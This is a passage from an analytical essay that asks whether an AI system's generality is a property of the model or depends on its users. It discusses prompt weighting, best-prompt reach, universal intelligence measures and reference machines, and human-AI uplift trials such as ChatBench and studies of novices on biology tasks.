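where the weights $w(t,p)$ add up to 1. The system fixes $r_M$ once the circumstances are stated, but it doesn't fix $w$. In the formula from Schellaert and colleagues, the weights are the probabilities that a particular user needs a task and words it in a particular way. Counting kinds of task above a minimum, as in the town, also depends on weights, because they determine the average for each kind.

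Giving every prompt the same weight isn't neutral. Nearly all possible strings of a hundred characters are gibberish, so an equal average over them would mostly measure how a model responds to gibberish. An equal average over tasks depends on how the tester divides them up. A tester could count only the best prompt for each task, but she would still have to choose the tasks. Weights don't have to come from users, since the 2021 metric gives each level of difficulty equal weight, but someone still has to choose the tasks at each level and write the prompts. If the score is meant to reflect practical use, the natural source for these choices is a population of users.

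People who think generality belongs to the system can still say that its full list of responses is fixed before anyone uses it and doesn't change with its users. But they have to give up the claim that this list alone determines a single correct score for generality. If they instead think generality depends on the user, they can say that a useful score for a beginner may differ from a useful score for an experienced user, but not that the model itself changes when one replaces the other.

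People who tie generality to users can still accept that a file of weights has fixed dispositions. Any object, even a brick, has a complete list of how it would respond to each input. The list matters because it separates disagreements about what a model would do, which further tests could settle, from disagreements about how much each result should count.

Some rankings don't depend on the weights. A System Z that scored 0.95 with a careful prompt and 0.65 with a plain one would beat both systems from the earlier example, X (0.9 and 0.3) and Y (0.7 and 0.6), whatever weights the two prompts were given. But the order of X and Y depends on the weights, as it does for any two systems that each do better somewhere, because a tester can put nearly all the weight on the entries where her preferred system wins. The dispute about single scores therefore remains for exactly these pairs.

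In practice, nobody can write out the complete list, so even a comparison like the one with Z relies on a sample. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that success on a capability test depends heavily on the examples chosen.

Fragility has the same structure. A glass has some chance of breaking if it falls from a given height, and that chance depends on the glass. People who call the glass "fragile" are judging those chances against the knocks that things usually get in handling. Two identical glasses are equally fragile because everyone applies the same rough standard to both, and that standard works because most people handle glasses in much the same way. A standard set of tasks and prompts would work as well for "general" only if people's own tasks and prompts were similar enough for one set to suit most of them.

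## Whether testing with the best possible prompt removes the user

Since no single set of prompts suits everyone, people who think generality belongs to the system may prefer to stop averaging over prompts. A tester could instead count a model as able to do a task if any prompt gets it done, just as a weightlifter's personal best is the most she has ever lifted, regardless of what she usually lifts. The florist's failed attempts at a delivery plan would then not affect the result, because her nephew's prompt worked.

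The idea behind testing with the best possible prompt is older than language models. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) examine how far a tester can give humans, animals and machines the same test by adapting the interface to each subject. A crow can't read instructions, so an experimenter has to present the task another way, and we learn little about the crow if the experimenter chooses badly. A language model's prompt is most of its interface, so it seems fair to look for the prompt that suits the model best.

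### The best prompt and the usual ones

Let $v(M,t,p)$ measure how well model *M* does task *t* with prompt *p*, on a scale from 0 to 1 that is the same whoever is asking. Let *T* be a fixed list of tasks and $\theta$ a pass mark. The model's reach is the share of tasks for which at least one prompt passes:

$$R_{\max}(M) = \frac{1}{|T|}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{t \in T : \max_p v(M,t,p) \ge \theta\bigr\}\Bigr|$$

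To find its range for a particular user *h*, we replace the maximum with an average over the prompts she is likely to write:

$$R_h(M) = \frac{1}{|T|}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{t \in T : \sum_p P(p \mid t,h,M)\,v(M,t,p) \ge \theta\bigr\}\Bigr|$$

In the town where everyone learned to prompt overnight, the model's range for its users rose from two kinds of task to four. Its reach with the best possible prompt was four kinds on both days, because a detailed prompt would also have worked on Monday, before the town learned to prompt.

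An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so a model's range for any user is at most its reach, provided the tester allows every prompt that users might write. The gap between the two is what a user could gain from better prompting, which a company would want to know before paying for a prompting course. Police officers assessing whether a model could help burglars should look at its reach, because they have to worry about the most skilful burglar. But reach is a poor guide for someone choosing a model for ordinary staff, since it could favour System X from the earlier example even in an office where nearly everyone writes plain prompts.

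Reach is also easy to overestimate. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of success with each of 100 prompts, and a tester tries each prompt ten times, there is about a two in three chance that at least one prompt will succeed nine or ten times. If the tester reports that prompt's result, she will overstate the model's reliability. She can correct for this by trying the winning prompt again on new problems.

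People also often use a model through a series of prompts. Schellaert and colleagues describe GLIDE, a program that draws a picture from a description and then redraws any area the user marks, following a new description. The user must decide which changes to request and in what order, and each choice depends on what she has just seen. To find the full range of what GLIDE can produce, a tester would need the best possible series of choices, which requires someone who is good at judging pictures as well as describing them.

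### A prompt for every computation

If prompts can be any length, a system's reach can become trivial. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that a single transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can be Turing-complete, meaning that it can compute anything that any computer can, given the right prompt.

More exactly, there is a transformer $\Gamma$ such that every computable function $\varphi$ has a finite prompt $\pi_\varphi$ for which

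$$\text{readout}\bigl(\text{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi \cdot \text{tokenize}(x))\bigr) = \varphi(x)$$

for every input *x* on which the function is defined. "Tokenize" turns the input into symbols that $\Gamma$ can read, the dot joins them to the end of the prompt, and "readout" picks the answer out of what $\Gamma$ writes. The transformer is the same for every function, and the prompt is the same for every input, however long the input is.

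Qiu and colleagues proved this by designing such a transformer. They first devised a simple machine with two endless tapes, whose cells each hold a 0 or a 1. A program for it is a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction tells the machine to halt, to move one cell along a tape, to write a 0 or a 1, or to jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a particular digit. This program, for example, changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0:

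- Instruction 0: if the cell holds 1, go to instruction 3.
- Instruction 1: write 1.
- Instruction 2: halt.
- Instruction 3: write 0.
- Instruction 4: halt.

The prompt contains a program of this kind, and $\Gamma$ carries it out. $\Gamma$ has no tapes, so it writes down each step and uses that record to work out what the tapes would hold. Without this written working, known as a chain of thought, a transformer can't even tell whether a string contains an odd or an even number of 1s. The method is fairly efficient, because the written working for a computation that takes a Turing machine *t* steps grows no faster than *t* log *t*.

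With no limit on prompts, $\Gamma$ can therefore do every task that anyone could write a program for. But it contains no Portuguese, tax law or recipes. To make it translate a menu, someone would have to put a complete translation program in the prompt. It is like an employee who can do any job as long as his manager dictates every movement of his hands. Almost everyone would say that the manager, not the employee, knows how to do the job.

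The theorem doesn't describe trained models directly. Qiu and colleagues designed $\Gamma$ for this purpose, and their proof doesn't show that training would produce anything like it. They assume that its arithmetic is exact, whereas real models round their numbers. It also gives all its attention to the symbols that match best, whereas real models distribute attention more smoothly, and its written working can be as long as the computation requires. A real model can handle only a limited amount of text and might make an error in a program of a million steps, so its reach could be well below 100 per cent.

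The theorem is still a serious problem for defining generality as unlimited reach, because a system can get full marks without any of the knowledge that makes people call a model general. The problem also becomes more practical as models improve, because the more reliably a model follows long instructions, the more of its reach will consist of things the prompt writer knew how to do.

### What a machine could become

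Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered a more general version of this problem a decade earlier, in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom* (2013). They observe that people usually judge animals, including humans, on what they could become rather than what they are. A potential ability is one that an animal or machine doesn't have yet but could acquire. A newborn baby can't speak, for instance, but has a potential for speech that a newborn kitten lacks.

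Potential is less informative for computers, because a universal machine can run any program. With the right one, it can become a chess player or a translator. *Cognitive Development and Potential* (2017), a chapter of a book by Hernández-Orallo, discusses whether such a machine could acquire any ability with the right "education" if speed didn't matter. If it could, and potential is all that counts, an old laptop with enough extra memory is as general as the best AI system.

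Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that when people talk about potential, they usually mean how quickly something would acquire an ability and how likely it is to do so, not just whether it could. This rules out the laptop, which is very unlikely to become a good translator by itself. But speed and likelihood depend on what the machine encounters, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe show that potential abilities depend on the distribution of environments. Similarly, a child's chance of learning the piano depends on whether there is one in the house.

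For a language model, the equivalent would be how quickly someone is likely to find a prompt that works. That would distinguish a chat model from $\Gamma$, but it brings back the probabilities that taking the maximum over prompts was supposed to remove.

### Short in which language, easy for whom?

The simplest fix is to limit the length of prompts. With a limit of 50 words, $\Gamma$ could do hardly anything useful, because nobody can fit a translation program into 50 words. A chat model could still translate the menu, because its prompt needs only "translate this into English" and the menu. The limit therefore separates systems that can already do a task from those that need the whole procedure in the prompt, which brings the test much closer to what people mean by generality.

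The tester now needs a unit for measuring prompt length. The Finnish word *taloissanikin* means "in my houses too", so a limit on words gives a Finnish speaker more room than an English speaker. A limit on characters would favour Chinese speakers. Testers could count tokens, the chunks of text a model processes, but different models divide the same sentence into different tokens. A sentence in a less common language also often takes more tokens.

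Vocabulary matters as well as grammar. A poet can ask for a villanelle in three words. Someone who doesn't know the term would have to describe a nineteen-line poem in which two lines repeat in a set pattern. A maximum over all short prompts always includes the poet's prompt, so it measures what the model would do for an imaginary user who knows every technical term in every language.

Length is also a poor measure of effort. "Yo be real" is only three words long, but few people would think of adding it to a prompt. A tester who cares about effort could limit the time it takes to find a prompt:

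$$R_{h,B}(M) = \frac{1}{|T|}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{t \in T : \max_{p\,:\,c_h(t,p) \le B} v(M,t,p) \ge \theta\bigr\}\Bigr|$$

Here $c_h(t,p)$ is how long person *h* would take to find prompt *p* for task *t*, and *B* is the time available. If the florist would take 40 minutes to find a good prompt for the delivery plan and her nephew would take one, a ten-minute limit puts the plan within his reach but not hers. When *B* is very small, the formula covers only the first wording that comes to mind. As *B* grows, the formula approaches unlimited reach, with the same risk of becoming trivial. For any limit in between, the tester has to specify who *h* is.

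A computer could search for prompts instead. Its effort is easy to measure, in seconds of computing time or in the number of prompts it tries. But the search program then stands in for a user, because the result depends on which prompts it tries first, which a programmer has to choose. Within an hour, a program that starts from requests typed by British nurses will find different prompts than one that starts from software engineers' requests.

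### A universal measure and its reference machine

The theory of machine intelligence has a closely related problem. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that was formal and objective and could serve as a practical test. They proposed to score an agent $\pi$, meaning anything that chooses actions, by

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V(\pi,\mu)$$

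Each $\mu$ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The sum covers every environment that a computer could produce. $V(\pi,\mu)$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

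Legg and Hutter justified these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If simple environments count for more, agents that expect simple explanations will tend to score better. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

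The formula includes no users, no norm group and no chosen list of tasks. Schellaert and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter for the common idea that generality is just success in a wide range of tasks, but think this idea needs replacing when people use a system as a tool. If the formula worked as intended, it would be the best example of a measure that depends on the system alone.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, since one command in one language may take a page in another. To calculate *K*, we therefore also have to pick a reference machine, a universal machine whose language we use to measure every program.

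The choice of reference machine makes little difference for many purposes. We can run programs written for one machine on another by putting a translation program in front of them, and its length doesn't depend on the program being translated. Changing the reference machine therefore changes *K* by no more than a constant. A thousand extra bits hardly matter if the program is a billion bits long. But *K* is in the exponent of Legg and Hutter's formula, so even ten extra bits can divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

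Two environments, a pair of levers and a maze, are enough to show the effect. Agent P earns 0.9 with the levers and 0.2 in the maze, while Agent Q earns 0.3 and 0.8. The programs in this table are unrealistically short to keep the numbers simple.

| Reference machine | Program for the levers | Program for the maze | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 4 bits | 0.24 | 0.13 |
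| Second | 4 bits | 2 bits | 0.11 | 0.22 |

P is more intelligent by the first machine and Q by the second, though neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the reference machine can change scores almost without limit. The Hutter here is the same one who helped to propose the measure. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score if the same reference machine defines both the agent and the measure. (Nobody could build AIXI exactly, because no program can compute what it would do.)

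We can make AIXI fail by finding out which action it takes first and defining an environment that gives no reward if an agent starts with that action, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. This environment is computable, so some reference machine gives it 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Under that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

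The same trick can also give a foolish agent a high score. For any agent that a computer can run, Leike and Hutter constructed an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows its usual policy but gives no reward once the agent departs from that policy. Putting enough weight on that environment brings the agent's score as close to the maximum as we like, even if the agent never does anything. And if agents have a limited lifetime, some reference machine gives them all the same score. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence by this measure is "entirely subjective".

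These machines may seem absurd, and Leike and Hutter agree that we should regard them as unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. They describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who tried to derive a stable set of weights for universal machines from how easily they can simulate one another, but found that none exists.

Another option is to accept only machines for which we can write short translation programs to and from a machine we already trust. But which machines we accept then depends on which one we trust, and the rule may not exclude much. For a margin of 0.001, one of Leike and Hutter's rigged machines needs at most ten extra bits to run programs written for the original. The translation program in the other direction has to describe the original machine, the margin and the favoured policy, so it may also be short when that policy is as simple as "do nothing".

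Even if people agreed on a reference machine, the measure wouldn't be easy to use. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that it is only asymptotically computable, so a computer can approach the true value but never calculate it exactly in finite time. They say this means that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

A limit on prompts resembles this measure because the length of a description depends on the machine that interprets it. The shortest prompt that gets a model to do a task is like the shortest program for that task, with the model as the machine that runs it. A chat model can translate a menu from a four-word prompt, while $\Gamma$ needs an entire program. The reference machine determines how much each environment counts, whereas a limit on prompts determines which prompts count at all. In both cases, a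 system's rank can depend on a choice that its weights don't determine.

### Ordinary languages and fair hints

Leike and Hutter's results are about the worst possible choice of machine, but nobody designed Portuguese to make a particular language model perform badly. If a translation between English and Portuguese, in either direction, is never more than 30 per cent longer than the original, any request that takes 100 words in one language takes at most 130 in the other. If a model also understands both languages equally well, its reach with 100 English words must lie between its reach with 75 Portuguese words and its reach with 130. If those two figures are 80 and 82 per cent, the choice of language hardly matters.

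This is a good reply, but a model may not perform equally well in both languages, which is why some people prompt in a language that isn't their own. The best score across all languages would come from the one in which the model performs best, so someone who speaks only Welsh would get less than that score suggests.

The reply also relies on a fact about people, because human languages have short expressions for things their speakers often need to mention, such as bread, debt and toothache. Intelligent octopuses might have a single word for a complicated manoeuvre with eight arms and need a paragraph for "invoice". A limit of 50 words in any human language is therefore suited to human needs in general. People who think generality belongs to the system could accept that, because the same standard would still apply to the florist and her nephew.

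Testers also need to keep the answer out of the prompt, which they can do by writing the prompt before they choose the problem. If a tester has to write her prompt before she knows which bakery's accounts the model will get, the prompt can't contain the forecast. Qiu and colleagues use a similar argument to show that their theorem doesn't rely on prompts that list every answer. The prompt for a function is finite, and there can be infinitely many inputs. Real tests have finitely many inputs, so testers would need a supply of problems that nobody has seen.

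This rule excludes answers but not methods, and the prompts for $\Gamma$ contain only methods. Reminding a model to include the rent is a fair hint, like one a manager might give a new employee. Giving it all the formulas for the forecast completes most of the task for it. Many degrees of help lie between these two, so the line between prompting and teaching could go almost anywhere.

A tester could draw the line by accepting only prompts from people who couldn't do the task themselves. Any expertise in the result would then have to come from the model. But the tester would have to choose these people, and might have to exclude the experienced baker, whose prompts are good partly because she knows what a forecast should contain.

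An expert can also reveal the answer during a conversation without stating it. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, and she tells the model to try again until it gives the right one. The model can find the answer just by eliminating the ones she rejects. A tester who wants to credit the model alone has to fix the follow-up messages in advance or have someone who doesn't know the answer write them.

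### When more effort stops helping

Elicitation is the work of finding prompts and settings that bring out what a system can do. A tester can measure a system's reach after different amounts of elicitation, and the choice of limit would matter much less if scores levelled off as that amount increased. Here are invented figures for two systems.

| Time spent on each task | Reach of System V | Reach of System W |
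|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 48% | 30% |
| 10 minutes | 61% | 52% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 70% |
| 1 day | 67% | 81% |

V has almost levelled off after an hour, so a tester can report its reach as about 67 per cent, and the figure will be roughly the same whether she stops after an hour or a day. W is still improving after a day, so any single figure for it depends heavily on when she stops. The ranking also depends on when she stops, since V is ahead of W at ten minutes and behind it at an hour.

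A test with a single protocol, like the one Zhou and colleagues used, gives only one point on such a curve. Shu and colleagues' 2026 experiments compare different amounts of guidance, and the large effect they found suggests that recent models still depend on what the prompt contains, at least on demanding tasks. But only the effect of general instructions is clearly evidence about elicitation, because adding knowledge about the particular problem to the prompt may do part of the task for the model. Neither effect shows where the scores would have stopped rising.

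A curve can also level off because the testers have run out of ideas. Before people discovered that asking a model to show its work improved its arithmetic, a tester could have tried hundreds of other wordings, seen no further improvement and concluded that she had found the model's limit. That one request would still have raised the score. Finding a prompt that works reliably shows that a task is within the model's reach, but the task may be within reach even if testers never find such a prompt. The measured reach is therefore a minimum, and it can rise as people learn more about prompting, even if the model never changes.

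Even a score that has levelled off doesn't show how much work it took to get there. Two systems could both reach 67 per cent, one after a minute's effort and the other after a day's. They are equally general if judged by their maximum scores, but almost anyone running a bakery would prefer the first. A tester can show the difference by publishing the whole curve of score against time spent, but she has to say whose time she counted, because an expert usually achieves more in a minute than a beginner does.

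## How much users change what a system achieves

Only trials with real people can show how much difference users make to a model's results. The most informative trials compare people alone, a model alone and people using the model, all on the same tasks. This shows how much the model helps people, and how much of what it can do alone is lost when people use it. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) that evaluators focus too much on what AI can do by itself.

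A model can help people a great deal and still do better without them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments, in which people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But on average, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis on the same topic, reports the two comparisons separately, but can make the second for only some experiments because the others did not test the AI alone.

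People and AI can also do better together than either does alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people alone and AI alone were about equally accurate on 122 test questions, and three ways of combining them raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 2.6 to 2.8. The questions were selected for low confidence, where a second opinion is most likely to help, so the gain on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

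### The same questions with and without a user

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides the clearest comparison for chatbots. The researchers took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. In their main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with help from either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, earning an extra ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers also tested each model on its own, asking it every question 50 times.

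The models' accuracy without a user depended a lot on how the researchers posed the questions. When the models had to answer with a single letter, their accuracy differed from that of the people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. When the researchers pasted in the question and its options and let the models answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points. So about half of the apparent effect of users came from the test format.

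In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. People with Llama did about as well as Llama alone, partly because they caught some of its mistakes. GPT-4o's lead over Llama therefore shrank from 25 points when the models answered freely by themselves to 9 when people went straight to the chatbot, and 5 when people first tried each question themselves. The smaller figures matter more to a company deciding whether the stronger model is worth its price.

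The results without users also poorly predicted which questions people would get right. Across questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy alone and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. If adding a user had made no difference, the correlation would have been around 0.9, even with the limited number of answers per question. Zhou and colleagues' ability profiles predicted quite well which questions a model would answer correctly in a standard test, but these correlations suggest that they would predict much less accurately which questions people using the model would get right.

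The study's main weakness is that its users had no reason of their own to ask their questions. They were assigned questions with four possible answers each, whereas the bakery owner has to work out her own question and has no answers to choose from. Both models are also old now.

### Novices, patients and laboratories

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people harder questions and much more time, up to 13 hours for some tasks. The 57 people they recruited had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Novices with access to several leading models from the first half of 2025 got about 17 per cent of answers right, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had only the internet. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy was about three and a half times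 as high.

The models often did better alone. On one set of questions they scored 0.61 alone and 0.42 with a novice in charge, and on another they scored 0.49 and 0.25. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a public collection of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21. That result is weak evidence, because a few participants found some of the questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. All these multiple-choice results come from only ten people.

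Testing people and models separately isn't enough to show how well people do with a model's help. One example is medical self-triage, which means deciding whether a symptom needs a doctor and how urgently. A review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, found that language models made the right choice in 58 to 76 per cent of cases and laypeople in 47 to 62 per cent. A layperson using a model might do better than either alone by catching the model's mistakes, or worse than either by leaving out a symptom and trusting the reply. In interviews reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people tended to use the technology to gather and analyse information, but put the information together and made the final decision themselves.

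In practical work, the model can't do the task alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 novices into two groups for eight weeks of laboratory tasks. One group could use the leading models of mid-2025 and the internet, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

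The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but there were so few successes that they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

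A trial like this is designed to measure how much a system helps a particular population. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends describing each trial by its AI system, the human outcome, the population and the alternative that people had. The laboratory trial's result can't be interpreted without knowing the population, because experienced technicians would probably succeed more often with or without a model, and the model might help them more or less than it helped novices. People who think generality belongs to the system can accept all of this and say that the trial measures the help a system gives, not its generality.

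### Being good with AI

People who use the same model can get very different results, and this might simply be because some of them are better at the task. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tested this by estimating two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Their method is related to the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. In simplified form, person *i* has a solo ability $\theta_i$ and an ability with AI $\kappa_i$, model *m* contributes $a_m$, and question *j* has difficulty $b_j$. The chances of a correct answer are then

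$$P_{\text{alone}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}, \qquad P_{\text{with AI}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\kappa_i+a_m-b_j)}}$$

Riedl and Weidmann found, in data from 667 people, that the ability to answer questions with AI is distinct from the ability to answer them alone. GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. Riedl and Weidmann also report that people with high solo ability still did best overall, but those with low solo ability gained the most.

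People who were better at working out what others know and don't know did better with AI, but no better alone. This makes sense, because a person asking for help has to realise that the chatbot can't see the question in front of her. The pattern might reflect some other difference between people, such as patience. But the quality of the AI's replies also varied with how well the same person was taking the other side's perspective from moment to moment, which a fixed trait can't explain.

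*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that people who gained more from AI on questions it could solve also tended to gain more on questions it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80. This suggests that being good with AI involves more than knowing when to copy its answer, since copying would do little good on questions the model can't solve. The paper also reports that the estimated benefit of AI was close to zero for someone with a perspective-taking score of zero, although that estimate is very uncertain.

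This study used the same two models and the same kind of data as Chang and colleagues, so we shouldn't count it as independent confirmation. But it also found that people's solo results don't reliably predict who will get the most out of a model. An employer who tests staff only on work done without a model could send the wrong people on a prompting course.

### A better model or better prompts?

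When people get better results from a new model, some of the improvement may come from how they change their prompts to suit it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured this with image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024). In December 2023, they gave each of 1,893 people a target picture and at least ten attempts to reproduce it. People didn't know whether they were using DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. A separate program scored how similar each result was to the target.

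People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target, by 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24 per cent longer. The researchers then ran each group's prompts on both models, to change the model while keeping the wording the same. The table shows the improvement over DALL-E 2 with the prompts written for it.

| Prompts written by people using | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
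|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

Results from the old prompts improved by 0.0084 on the new model, which is 51 per cent of the total gain. Jahani and colleagues credit the rest to users adapting their prompts.

That conclusion depends on which change we make first. If we change the prompts first, they add only 0.0020, which could easily be chance, and the new model then adds 0.0144, or 88 per cent of the total. A fairer summary is that the model alone accounts for 51 per cent, the prompts alone for 12 per cent, and the remaining 37 per cent appears only when the new prompts are used with the new model. The researchers changed the model first, which is realistic because people usually adapt after an upgrade, but that is no reason to credit the 37 per cent to the users rather than the model.

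The study covers one upgrade of an image program and one unusual task, so the percentages may be quite different for language models. Its method of running everyone's prompts on every model is useful far beyond this case.

### Dividing up the variation

We can extend the same idea to many models, users and tasks. Let $Y_{mut}$ be the score that user *u* gets with model *m* on task *t*. We can write it as

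$$Y_{mut} = \mu + a_m + b_u + c_t + (ab)_{mu} + (ac)_{mt} + (bc)_{ut} + e_{mut}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and every other term is a departure from what the earlier terms predict. The variation in scores splits into seven parts, one for each departure. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses the same seven-part division for essay marks, with writers in place of users and markers in place of models.

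| Part | If this part is large |
|---|---|
| Model | Some models do better for everyone |
| User | Some people get better results from any model |
| Task | Some tasks are hard for everyone |
| Model and user | Some people do unusually well with a particular model |
| Model and task | A model has strengths and weaknesses that show up whoever is asking |
| User and task | Some people do well at certain tasks with any model |
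| All three, plus chance | A model suits certain people for certain tasks, or results vary randomly |

Systems X and Y illustrate this. X scores 0.9 with a careful user's prompt and 0.3 with a plain user's, while Y scores 0.7 and 0.6. With one task and two users, the variation in scores can be divided into parts due to the system, the user and the combination of the two. The overall average is 0.625. X averages 0.6 and Y averages 0.65, while the careful user averages 0.8 and the plain user 0.45. Using sums of squares, about 1 per cent of the variation comes from the system, 65 per cent from the user and 33 per cent from the combination.

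The order of X and Y changes because of the 33 per cent, not the 65 per cent. If a careful prompt added 0.35 to every model's score, users would have a large effect on scores, but everyone would still agree on which model was better. So a large gap between experts and beginners doesn't by itself show which view of generality is right.

For generality, we also want to know whether a model has the same strengths and weaknesses for different users. We can compare the variation that comes from a model's own pattern across tasks with the variation that comes from all three together:

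$$\frac{\sigma^2_{mut}}{\sigma^2_{mt}+\sigma^2_{mut}}$$

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses this ratio for measurements of what AI models prefer, with measuring instruments in place of users. A ratio close to 0 means that a model's pattern of strengths stays much the same across users or instruments. A ratio close to 1 means that the measured pattern belongs to the pairing of the model with a particular user or instrument, rather than to the model itself. Random variation can also raise the ratio, because it is counted in the part for all three. The paper therefore checks what the method gives on invented data with no instrument effect, and a study of users would need a similar check.

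Most existing figures concern researchers' choices rather than users. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested how safely five models behaved with four harnesses and four benchmarks. About 59 per cent of the variation arose because the models' relative performance differed between benchmarks, but the results are very uncertain because only five models were tested. By contrast, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that prompts made little difference, even in combination with particular models. However, it compared three common prompting strategies used by trained researchers, which are probably much more alike than messages from a florist and an accountant.

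No trial with real users has measured all seven parts. Chang and colleagues assigned each person just one of the two models, so they can't tell whether someone who did well with GPT-4o is good with chatbots in general or only with GPT-4o. Finding out would require the same people to use both models. Jahani and colleagues ran each prompt on every model, which is easier but leaves out the changes people would have made after seeing the replies.

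### Who is responsible for the gap?

Working out what unclear users need is part of generality, and a benchmark made up of complete questions doesn't test it. So when a model does better alone than with people, the gap may come partly from the model's weakness at this, as well as from people failing to draw out an ability it has.

Chang and colleagues' conversations contain evidence for both readings. They looked at over 300 conversations in which a person using GPT-4o got a question wrong that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself. In 36 per cent of these, GPT-4o gave the right answer and the person chose another. It gave a wrong answer in 21 per cent and no clear answer in 43 per cent. These figures are approximate because another copy of GPT-4o sorted the conversations. In most of the failures, then, the person had no correct answer from GPT-4o to accept or reject.

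In 69 per cent of these conversations, the person's first real message wasn't close to the original question. Many people asked a related question that left out something important. For example, one question in the study asks which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 doesn't give 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. If a user types only "what number rounds to 500?", the model can't work out that the answer is 559, however good it is at arithmetic. So far, this supports the view that people failed to draw out an ability the model had.

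Without the options, the model couldn't answer straight away, but it could have asked for them. Their absence therefore doesn't explain why the conversation ended without a correct answer.

Users sometimes get correct answers from a model that it rarely gives when tested alone. Some conversations ended with the person choosing correctly on questions that the model alone got right less than 10 per cent of the time. In nearly half of those conversations, the model had given the right answer. Testing a model without users can therefore underestimate what it can do, as well as overestimate what people will get from it.

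One way to separate the two readings is to keep people's prompts the same and change the model. In Jahani and colleagues' experiment, DALL-E 3 produced better pictures than DALL-E 2 from identical prompts. Some of the earlier shortfall therefore came from the older model, although DALL-E 3's more accurate drawing may have mattered as much as its better understanding of the prompts.

The researchers also tested a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts without telling them. The rewriting removed 58 per cent of the new model's advantage, though it should have helped if the users' wording was the problem. The advantage shrank because GPT-4 often added unwanted details or changed what people meant. GPT-4 could write a detailed description but apparently couldn't tell that these people wanted an exact copy, which supports the view that understanding what someone wants is a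 separate ability. However, the prompts may never have mentioned that the users were copying a picture.

Another way to measure users' effect is to keep the model the same and change the people. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and found that people and AI seemed to do better together when people learned afterwards whether their answers were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people also got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. This suggests that people can learn when to rely on a model, though other differences between the experiments compared may explain the results.

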